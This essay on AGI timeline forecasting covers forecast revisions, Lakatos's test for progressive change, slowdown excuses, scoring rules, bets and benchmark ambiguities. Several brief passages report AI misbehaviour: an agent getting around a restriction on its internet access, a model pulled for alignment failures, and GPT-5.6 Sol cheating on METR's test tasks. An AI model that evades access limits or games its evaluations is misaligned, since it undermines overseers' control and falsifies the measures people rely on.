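Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025. Uneventful time alone would have moved it later, so he must have taken the progress of those two years as evidence for an earlier date. During 2025 he moved it about three and a half years later, much more than a quiet year would justify even under the Lindy rule. His median was two and a half years away at the start of 2025 and five years away at the end, so he had concluded that AGI was further off than he had thought, rather than just moving the date as time passed.

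Kokotajlo and Lifland also gave reasons for their revisions. In February 2025 Kokotajlo attributed his to an argument about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work, though he suspected that slower gains from pretraining had already made him receptive to it. Lifland lengthened his forecast in July because he had corrected errors in the timelines model and seen evidence of "downlift", presumably METR's summer finding that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. In November he revised his forecast again because of early results from a new model.

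Their dates then moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had revised its measurements, and new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5, down from 5.5 for both.

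Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one year at an 80% success rate, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Reaching the lower threshold takes about 1.6 fewer doublings, or a little over six months less at his new rate. The change therefore accounts for perhaps a third of his revision, and less if the doublings are getting faster.

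The August revision was smaller. Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030. They had added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue, and both gave similar dates to the method based on time horizons. Kokotajlo was struck by the agreement and became somewhat more confident. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three methods, and the AI Futures Project concedes that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland had looked at the results of a simplified version before choosing some of his numbers.

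The largest revision came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi. This milestone is more demanding than the automated coder. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

We can roughly apply the movement test to Kokotajlo. Suppose his probability of AGI by the end of 2027 was 50% at the beginning of 2025, 20% in January 2026 and 60% in November 2026. The first figure follows roughly from his median at the time, the second is a guess, and the third lies within the range that the project's members gave. His movement is then 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, while his uncertainty has fallen by only 0.01. A rational forecaster could still make these two swings up to about 20% of the time, so the record is only weak evidence that he overreacts,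 first to disappointing news and then to encouraging news.

But thezvi accuses the forecasters of the opposite fault. He thinks the November revisions were in the right direction but too late, because anyone who had listened to the companies should have made them months before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. The movement test can detect this fault too. Someone who goes from 50% to 90% in one step moves by 0.16, as much as the uncertainty falls. Someone who stops at 70% on the way moves by only 0.08, though the uncertainty falls by the same amount. A forecaster who habitually takes several small steps in the same direction is probably reacting too slowly.

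Companies' incentives to exaggerate were also a reason to wait. Even METR's figure is less certain than the size of the revision suggests. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. At the bottom of that wider range, the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and his colleagues attributed to AI would shrink to 1.08, and they would have to reverse a large part of the revision.

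### New predictions or only new dates

Giving reasons for moving a date isn't enough to show learning, because people can nearly always think of a reason for a miss. In a 1970 essay on scientific research programmes, the philosopher Imre Lakatos developed Popper's rule about adjusting auxiliary assumptions. In his terms, a change is progressive if it predicts something new, and better still if the prediction comes true. If the change only accounts for the failure, the programme is degenerating.

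Astronomy has examples of both learning and evasion. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that place. Le Verrier later tried to explain Mercury's odd orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan. Nobody confirmed that Vulcan existed, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit without it.

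Elon Musk's dates for self-driving cars are a good example of degeneration. In late 2015 he expected full autonomy in about two years. In 2019 he expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. In January 2021 he was highly confident that a Tesla would drive itself more reliably than a person that year, and in January 2022 he said he would be shocked if this didn't happen in 2022. Tesla launched a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor it.

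If each of these four dates had a 50% chance of being right, Musk would have had a one in sixteen chance of missing them all. At 90% confidence, which seems closer to his language, the chance would have been one in ten thousand. He also kept naming dates a year or two away. Someone learning from the misses would have started to allow more time, as the Lindy forecaster does and as Kokotajlo did in 2025.

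Kokotajlo's lower requirement for an automated coder is harder to classify. It makes the forecast easier to refute, because he will be wrong sooner if AI systems reach a one-year horizon and companies still need their engineers. But he was responding to Opus 4.6's "impressiveness", which isn't a measurement, and he didn't say beforehand what performance would lead him to keep the three-year requirement or raise it. So nobody can check that a disappointing model would have moved him the other way.

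The August model does better by Lakatos's standard. In its simplest version, Kokotajlo assumes that AI makes programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over their unaided speed. This gain doubles every five months, and the automated coder arrives when programmers are 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. His median was earlier because he also relied on a fuller model and other evidence. The simple version implies that programmers should be three times as fast in January 2027 and five times as fast that June, long before the automated coder is due.

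The forecasters still have to agree on how to measure the speed-up. Estimates available in August ranged from 1.04 times, the low end of a METR study with a known downward bias, to 4 times, the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Anyone who could choose among these estimates in January could report either that the forecast had succeeded or that it had failed.

The same project's response to the November surprise is partly defensive. It kept the old model and threw out every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate, so the remaining futures were bound to fit. But the filtering also produced a new and very risky prediction, a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, while most of Lifland and colleagues' simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. We should know fairly soon whether the filtered model is any good.

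Redwood Research's post on software tasks is a good example of a revision. The author says that a gap he had put at fourfold turned out to be about twentyfold, and he points to the older post where he made the mistake. He also makes a testable claim. AI systems have shorter time horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks, and he thinks the difference is a factor of two or three and isn't growing rapidly. Naam, however, says that the gap between forecasts and real work widens every month. More data of the kind in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) should help to settle this disagreement. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

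Lakatos's standard is less useful for judging crowds. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of AGI went from about 50 years away to about five, according to Sarma and colleagues. In July 2026 the site's list of AGI questions showed a median of October 2032 for the first general AI system. The site fixes the definition in advance, so forecasters can't change it. But the crowd's membership changes, so the median can move without anybody changing their mind. The median also doesn't come with a theory, so we can't tell which assumption the crowd gave up.

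Bouchard worried that believers in imminent AGI might redefine success so that they turn out to have been right, or postpone the date without rethinking why they had expected it. Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived, with no definition attached, is close to the first of these evasions. The AI Futures Project has also changed its milestones. It used the superhuman coder in 2025, then the slightly weaker automated coder, and in November 2026 it made the stronger superhuman AI researcher its headline. Someone who reads only the headlines can't compare the dates. The project has a good defence, because it defines each milestone and publishes a history of its AGI forecasts under a single definition.

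The second evasion is easy to confuse with the update the arithmetic requires. If a year passes without the predicted event, a forecaster who moves her median a year later may have nothing to rethink, especially if she had given the event only a 13% chance of happening that year. If she had given it an 80% chance, she should doubt the reasoning behind that number, and forecasting 80% again for the following year would be the evasion Bouchard describes. Lakatos allowed that a scientist may reasonably stay with a degenerating research programme in the hope that it will recover, as long as she admits how badly it has been doing.

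### Can a deliberate slowdown explain a miss?

A forecaster whose date passes without AGI may say that the forecast was right but people slowed down. Before August 2026, nobody could have judged this excuse in the AI Futures Project's case, because its members hadn't agreed on whether their forecasts allowed for slowdowns. Their documentation implied that they did, but some members had explicitly assumed no slowdowns. In August they decided that their forecasts apply only if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible.

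In November they used a different condition, that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a stock-market crash left AI companies short of money, progress would be slower than is technically feasible, but nobody would have slowed it deliberately. The August forecasts would then no longer apply, but the November ones would. A forecaster shouldn't be able to choose between the conditions afterwards, because that would let her excuse a wrong forecast.

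It is fairly easy to put a limit on how large a miss a slowdown can explain. If work stops completely for a time and then resumes where it left off, every later milestone arrives late by the length of the stop. If work continues at a fraction s of its normal pace for a period L, the delay is:

delay = L × (1 − s)

The fairest way to grade a forecast after a slowdown is to extend its deadline by the length of the delay and then judge it as usual. If progress runs at half speed for two years, for example, the extension is one year.

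The pauses of 2026 were short. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got around a restriction on its internet access, OpenAI paused further training and tool use for its most capable models. thezvi reports in *AI #188* that OpenAI also had to pull GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures. OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November, so this interruption probably lasted two months at most.

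Pauses at different companies shouldn't be added together, because the forecasts depend on whichever company is ahead. A delayed release matters even less, since a company can use a model internally before releasing it. Two months is therefore a generous allowance for everything that happened in 2026. If a forecaster gave a 90% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, it would be fair to wait until the end of February 2028 before counting the forecast as a miss. If there were still no such AI in 2029, the pauses couldn't excuse her forecast.

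A slowdown like the one Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for would be different, because it could excuse nearly every forecast for 2027 until 2028 or 2029. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and he wants to gain a year or two. Such a slowdown became a little more likely that autumn, because the White House accord let the companies meet to agree on safety standards.

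Two months after Amodei's essay, METR's report gave no sign that Anthropic was slowing down. Outsiders will need a measure of pace to tell whether a slowdown has happened and how large it was. OpenAI has proposed one, as Zvi reported in late November. It published figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining and asked other companies to do the same. If they do, a real pause should show up as a flat stretch in the curve of those figures, and a forecaster who blames a pause for her missed date will have to point to that stretch.

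Forecasters can make the excuse testable by stating how likely they think a slowdown is. Suppose one gives the superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and 10% if somebody does, and thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown. Her overall forecast is then:

0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.50

If a slowdown comes, her 60% forecast no longer counts because it assumed there wouldn't be one, but her 20% chance of a slowdown still does. A forecaster who put that chance at 2% and then blames a slowdown for her miss is admitting that the 2% was a bad forecast.

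A forecast may even cause the slowdown that makes it wrong. The sociologist Robert Merton, who introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, also described prophecies that defeat themselves because people act on them. Sarma and colleagues treat this as one of the basic limits on AGI forecasting. Lifland and his colleagues wrote in November that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, an industry-wide pause is urgent. If companies pause because they believe this, such a system may not arrive in 2027.

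Forecasting an early date may also have the opposite effect, by persuading investors to put in more money and companies to race each other, which would bring AGI closer. If the forecast then came true, that might be partly because people believed it.

Anyone who claims that a forecast failed because people heeded its warning needs evidence that a slowdown happened, that it lasted long enough to explain the miss, and that the warning helped cause it. Even then, the forecast's predictions for dates before the slowdown still count. If programmers at the leading company are no faster in January 2027 than they were in August 2026, a pause that begins in March 2027 can't be the reason.

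## How can a forecast about AGI be scored before AGI arrives?

If a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, we may not know for years how good her forecast was. In the meantime, we can score her predictions about nearer events, such as next year's benchmark results, and the probability she gave to AGI arriving in each year that has already ended. Both methods require questions precise enough to have a clear answer.

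### From a claim to a question

A good forecasting question has a deadline, a threshold, a source for the facts, and a judge who decides the outcome when the source is unclear. Forecasters call these the resolution criteria. Public claims about AI usually lack some of them, even when they contain numbers.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all the code in twelve months (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the design decisions.

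That gives a deadline of September 2025 and a threshold of 90%, but Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or what counts as code. Suppose he meant all professional programming. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al., 2025) trained a classifier to tell AI-written Python from human-written Python. The human examples were functions from 2018, before capable AI existed, and the AI examples were made by having one language model describe a function in English and another rewrite it from the description. The study estimated that at the end of 2024 AI was writing about 29–30% of the Python functions by American contributors to GitHub, a code-sharing site (reported in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, 2026). For the forecast to come true, that share would have had to triple in nine months.

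The other readings concern only Anthropic. Their figures are rough estimates from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, made about seven months after the speech and based partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff. "Merged" code is code that programmers have added to a shared codebase.

| What "the code" means | AI's share | Was the prediction right? |
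|---|---|---|
| All professional code | about 30% of US Python functions in late 2024 | Almost certainly not |
| Lines merged across Anthropic | about 50% | No |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | closer to 90% than 50% | Possibly |
| Lines merged by certain Anthropic teams | about 90% | Yes |

In an interview that autumn, Amodei called his prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he answered "on many teams". Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded the prediction "False in the relevant sense" because she doesn't think the number of lines is a relevant measure. A reader in a thread headed *Dario Amodei* asked whether Amodei hadn't meant the number of lines. The reader also doubted that it was charitable to limit the claim to Anthropic, since AI may well write more of the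 code at companies that do routine work.

A forecast's score can also depend on the source used. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, put AI's share of code across the company at "pretty much 100%". Four months later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the share at more than 80% of merged lines, and explained that the company's leaders' public estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code.

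A question that avoids most of these disputes would be:

> Will AI systems have written at least 90% of the lines of code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase in September 2025?

The question's writer would exclude code generated as training data and count a line as AI-written only if nobody rewrote it before merging. The answer would come from an official Anthropic document that explains how the company measured the share of AI-written code. If Anthropic published no such document by the end of the year, a named outsider would estimate the share, or cancel the question if it was too close to call. Once the question was written, forecasters would give probabilities, which Amodei didn't do.

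A precise forecasting question can still measure the wrong thing. An author at Redwood Research guesses that even if AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's merged code, the company's engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. A question about the speed-up itself would better show how close AI is to automating research, though the speed-up is much harder to measure.

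The website AI Digest had to settle many such details for a survey about AI progress in 2025. On a test of software engineering, it accepted only scores from a system's first attempt, because programmers at work can't submit five solutions and keep whichever passes. When the AI company xAI bought the social network X, AI Digest decided to count only xAI's revenue from AI. Eli Lifland chose the scoring method and made the final decisions on outcomes. He had also submitted a forecast, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard, as he explains in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Anonymity gave him one less reason to favor his own forecast, but a judge who hadn't forecast would have been better.

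### Two scoring rules

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the most common score in 1950. If p is the probability that a forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the Brier score is:

(p − o)²

Lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time.

The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so again lower is better. With base 2 logarithms, the score is measured in bits, and halving the probability given to the actual outcome adds one bit to the score.

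Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating what she believes. Suppose she believes that an event has a 30% chance. If she reports p, she expects a Brier score of:

0.30 × (1 − p)² + 0.70 × p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.30)²

Reporting an honest 30% gives her the best expected score, 0.21. Reporting 10% or 50% gives her 0.25, and reporting 0% gives her 0.30. If the score were the distance between p and o, without the square, she would expect 0.42 from an honest 30% and only 0.30 from a false 0%, so she would do best by claiming to be certain.

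One forecaster might give AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, while another gives it 5%.

| Forecast | Brier score if AGI doesn't arrive | Brier score if it does | Log score if AGI doesn't arrive | Log score if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.51 bits | 1.74 bits |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.07 bits | 4.32 bits |

A single outcome is weak evidence of which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and another gives 5%. If 2027 ends without AGI, the second will have the better score. But even if 30% was exactly the right probability, the second forecaster had a 70% chance of scoring better.

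The two rules differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong. If AGI arrives, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a forecast of 0.1% gets 0.998, which is hardly worse, but their log scores are 6.6 and 10 bits. For a forecast as confident as Bouchard's, the log score is more informative because it distinguishes "very unlikely" from "almost impossible". However, a forecast of exactly 0% gets an infinitely bad log score if the event happens, so some people prefer the Brier score.

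The difference between two log scores is also the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so an observer can use it to decide how far to shift trust from one forecaster to the other. An author at Redwood Research interpreted Amodei's claim as a 65% chance within six months, which leaves 35% for a miss. The author had predicted a miss, and guesses that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit if he had written down his full forecast. A 75% chance of a miss would have given him that margin, because one bit is a factor of two and 0.75 is slightly more than twice 0.35.

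### How many questions does it take?

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. To check this, we need many such events. If n of them are independent and each has a 70% chance, the share that happens will fall within 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / n) of 70% about 95% of the time. For a margin of ten percentage points, we need:

n = 0.21 × (1.96 / 0.10)² ≈ 81

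It takes about 80 questions to measure a 70% success rate to within ten points, and about 320 to measure it to within five. AI Digest's survey had eleven questions, by Ajeya Cotra's count in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence: five about benchmarks, four about OpenAI's risk levels, one about revenue and one about public opinion.

The outcomes of questions about AI aren't independent. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, and the best reported scores rose on both FrontierMath, from 2% to 24%, and SWE-bench Verified, the test of software engineering. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that results on the survey's benchmarks tend to be correlated, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying ability. A forecaster who expects fast progress can therefore be right about all of them in a year when progress is fast, without much skill.

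Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent questions a set is worth. If the average correlation between outcomes is r, then n questions are worth about:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between questions is 0.1, 80 questions provide about as much information as nine independent ones, and no number of questions can provide more than ten independent ones would. Adding more benchmarks to this year's list won't help much. Asking about several different years and less closely related subjects should help more, because it lowers the correlation.

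A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing which events are more likely than others. If 30% of the events on a list happen, a forecaster who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, and her average Brier score is 0.21. Suppose a second forecaster can sort the list into one half where 10% of events happen and another where 50% do. If she answers 10% for the first half and 50% for the second, she is just as well calibrated but gets a better (lower) score of 0.17.

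### Scoring a whole timeline

We can score a full timeline by turning it into yearly questions, such as whether AGI will have arrived by the end of 2027 or by the end of 2028. The table shows the scores of an early and a late forecaster in an invented case where AGI arrives in 2030.

| By the end of | Early forecaster's chance | Late forecaster's chance | AGI yet? | Early forecaster's Brier score | Late forecaster's Brier score |
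|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 5% | No | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 2028 | 45% | 10% | No | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 2029 | 55% | 15% | No | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 2030 | 63% | 20% | Yes | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| 2031 | 70% | 25% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.56 |

Over the five years, the early forecaster's total is 0.82 and the late forecaster's is 1.24, so the early forecaster wins. If the scoring had stopped after 2030, the late forecaster would have won, with 0.68 against 0.73. The organiser therefore has to choose the years in advance.

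The logarithmic score avoids this problem if we score each year only on the chance each forecaster gave to AGI arriving that year if it hadn't arrived before. The early forecaster gave a 70% chance to no AGI in 2027, then 55/70 to none in 2028 and 45/55 to none in 2029. These multiply to 45%, the chance she gave to no AGI by the end of 2029. The late forecaster gave this an 85% chance. The three years therefore count as only one observation, which would lower an observer's trust in the early forecaster from 50% to 35%.

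If AGI arrives in 2030, the series ends. The early forecaster had given that year a probability of 8% and the late one 5%, so trust in the early forecaster ends up at 62%. Even AGI's arrival would leave it fairly unclear which of the two had the better forecast.

The forecasts being compared must come from the same date. Someone who lowers her probability of AGI in 2027 to 1% on 30 December 2027 shouldn't get the same credit as someone who said 1% two years earlier. She can revise her forecast as often as she likes, provided we score each version separately.

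### Bets

A bet also turns a belief into a number, and whoever is wrong pays. Someone who risks a dollars to win b dollars should take the bet only if she thinks her chance of winning is above a / (a + b). Taylor's collection includes a bet between Tamay Besiroglu and the mathematician Daniel Litt about whether, within five years, AI will be able to write number theory papers good enough for a leading journal, for no more than $100,000 each. Besiroglu has 3 to 1 odds in his favour, so he breaks even at 25%. The bet implies that he thinks the chance is at least 25% and that Litt thinks it is at most 25%, but it doesn't show how far apart their estimates are.

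Someone who bets that AGI will arrive by a deadline has little reason to accept a payment that comes only after AGI. The money may be useless by then, because AI has killed everyone or made everyone rich, or it may never be paid, because nobody enforces old debts. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay at once, and for the believer to repay a larger sum at the deadline if AGI hasn't arrived.

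The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017, although it was about extinction and not just AGI. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030.

It looks as if the bet suits anyone in Caplan's position who thinks the chance of extinction is below 50%. But he could have invested the money instead. If a sceptic pays X now, is due Y after T years, and could earn a yearly return of i elsewhere, the break-even probability is:

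p = 1 − X × (1 + i)^T / Y

With a return of 5% above inflation, Caplan's $100 would have grown to $189 over thirteen years, so the bet is attractive to him only if he thinks the risk is below about 6%.

The believer has to make a similar calculation. Doubling a sum in thirteen years is 5.5% interest a year, and a believer who can borrow from a bank for less would do better with the loan, since she doesn't expect to have to repay that either. A reader of Cotra's post raised this when offering to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. The reader could invest the money and Cotra could take out loans, so the reader asked for terms that would suit them both, but there may not be any. The sceptic also has to trust that someone who expects the world to change completely will have the money ready years later.

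### When the measuring instrument changes

Even a carefully written question can fail if its source changes before the deadline. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would report a "High" risk of persuasion for any of its models by the end of 2025. That April, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion outside the framework AI Digest had relied on. It also replaced the framework's four risk levels with two, High and Critical. Two other questions asked whether models would reach "Medium", which was no longer a level, but models had already reached it before the change.

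The judges cancelled the persuasion question, which had a median forecast of 40%. AI Digest expected the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to be cancelled too, since OpenAI had also redefined that category, but Epoch AI reports that the judges eventually answered it "yes". The median forecast of 30% therefore received a Brier score of 0.49, whereas it would have received no score if the question had been cancelled. A careful question writer copies the original definition into the question and names someone to apply it if the company stops doing so.

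SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, had a different fault, in that some of its tests rejected correct solutions. The median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 88%, and the actual figure was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that bad problems explained the shortfall, since other analyses had put the benchmark's error rate at 5 to 10%. OpenAI abandoned the benchmark in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% of which had tests that rejected correct solutions.

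That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. A system that solved everything correctly might have scored only 84%. If so, the forecasters' 88% was too high partly because of the test. But OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate their scores, so the score without either fault is unknown.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later reported that the best pass rate on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Switching an open question to the new test would be unfair to forecasters, who had made no prediction about it. It is better to name a backup measure at the start, to be used if the first one fails.

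A forecast question based on a benchmark score should name the benchmark's version and say what happens if its owner corrects it. Epoch AI corrected its FrontierMath benchmark in June 2026, fixing errors in 42% of the problems and leaving 43 problems in the hardest tier, which originally had 50. The same system can now have a different score on each version, so a question such as "Will any system pass 50%?" may have two answers. It also helps to specify which problems count. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions, so a score on the problems it couldn't see is better evidence.

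Time horizons can be even more ambiguous. In June 2026 METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks in its tests. The model's 50% time horizon depends on what one does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
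| Count it as success | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

If someone had asked whether METR would measure a horizon of more than 24 hours by the end of June, the answer would be "no" under the first treatment and "yes" under the other two. METR normally counts cheating as failure, so a question that specified its standard method would have a clear answer. But METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The question writer could require the whole confidence interval to lie above 24 hours, or say in advance that an estimate doesn't count if METR doesn't consider it robust.

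Cancelling a forecasting question when its measure stops working can bias the record. METR's tests become unreliable when systems can do very long tasks, and benchmarks stop being useful when systems solve nearly everything. If judges cancel questions whenever this happens, they will mostly remove cases where progress was fast, along with the correct predictions of it. Using a second measure, or letting a judge estimate the result, is usually better than leaving the question unanswered.

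Forecasters can also be given wrong background information. AI Digest gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion for three AI companies' combined yearly revenue rate, but the OpenAI part was several months old. Epoch AI puts the true figure at about $6.4 billion. For a cybersecurity test, AI Digest listed a best score of 35%, though a government institute had already measured 45%. When forecasts start from outdated numbers, their accuracy partly reflects the quality of the survey, so each figure should come with its date.

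### From next year's benchmarks to AGI

These methods can identify who is good at answering short questions about AI. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record on AGI itself, because no forecast of its arrival has come true and most older predictions were too vague to check. They cite a study in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions and found that experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts' forecasts or from earlier forecasts that had already failed.

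They also warn that a forecaster may be well calibrated on whether a system will pass 90% on a particular test this year but badly calibrated on when AI will match people at everything. AI researchers know the technology but usually have little training in forecasting, while the best general forecasters usually know less about the technology. Nobody yet has evidence about which kind of expertise matters more for forecasting AGI, so a poll that gives one group more weight relies on a guess.

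The connection between short-term questions and AGI also depends on why someone expects a particular date. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away, whereas Lifland expects it much sooner. According to Epoch AI, an important difference between them is how strongly they treat benchmark scores as evidence of progress towards AGI. They could both correctly predict next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

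## How have AI forecasts done so far?

By most definitions AGI doesn't exist yet, so every forecast that it would arrive by a date now past was wrong. Predictions of benchmark scores, company revenue and computing power have a more useful record, because many can now be checked and some were right. But forecasters often grade their own predictions, and several of the best-known results depend on what the graders chose to count.

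### Old predictions of human-level AI

The best-known study of old AGI predictions is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. They started with 257 predictions about AI, the earliest from 1950, and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the 95 predicted it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Forecasters do not seem to have learned from earlier predictions, since for decades they kept predicting human-level AI in about twenty years.

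A forecaster can honestly keep predicting that human-level AI is twenty years away, though. Someone who gives it a 3.4% chance of arriving in each year will always have a median twenty years away. If she had started in 1950, she would have given a 12% chance that it would not arrive by 2012, so its absence by then hardly refutes her.

Sarma and colleagues still cited the study's comparison of experts with non-experts in 2026, but it rests on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet. They thought it recorded whether each person was an expert, when it recorded how the person had arrived at a prediction. They agreed that this was an error. So the study doesn't show whether expertise helps in forecasting AGI.

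### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey is a better test, because 421 people answered the same questions and their answers could be checked on a fixed date. The table compares the median forecasts with the results, according to Epoch AI. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and the last column shows how many of these ranges contained it.

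| Question | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
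| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73.0% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and when they were far off, progress was usually faster than expected. SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark with a result clearly below the median forecast. Forecasters did worse on events outside the laboratory, expecting about half the revenue the companies reached and roughly three times as much public concern as the polls found.

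Across all seven questions, about 77% of the 80% ranges contained the result, so the people who gave ranges were close to well calibrated on average. But only 111 to 149 people gave a usable range on each question. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after first publishing its analysis, and the 77% may still be based on the lower result.

The forecast for FrontierMath was partly lucky. AI Digest found that people who answered after OpenAI announced o3 were generally more bullish. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, and combining the two groups gave almost exactly the right answer. The later group saw a higher starting score from OpenAI's own tests, but the final result came from Epoch AI, whose best score for o3 was only 18.7%.

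Some of the forecasters' written explanations help account for the misses. Many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on Cybench because a model that hacks well attracts scrutiny. Many also expected revenue to keep doubling or tripling each year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The median revenue forecast would have been too low even with the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, because its implied growth of 3.4 times would have given only about $22 billion.

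Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, has written that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, except possibly on revenue. That exception is large, because even a group that expected fast progress underestimated how much customers would pay.

AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The AI Futures Project notes that, taken naively, the respondents' forecasting success would suggest the world is roughly on track for HLMI in 2030.

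People who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast a year of benchmark results about as well as those who expected it by 2030, though the early group had tended to predict higher benchmark scores. The later group's forecasts scored 0.059 on average, and the early group's scored −0.014. Higher is better, and the leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2, so the gap is tiny. If the two groups were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time.

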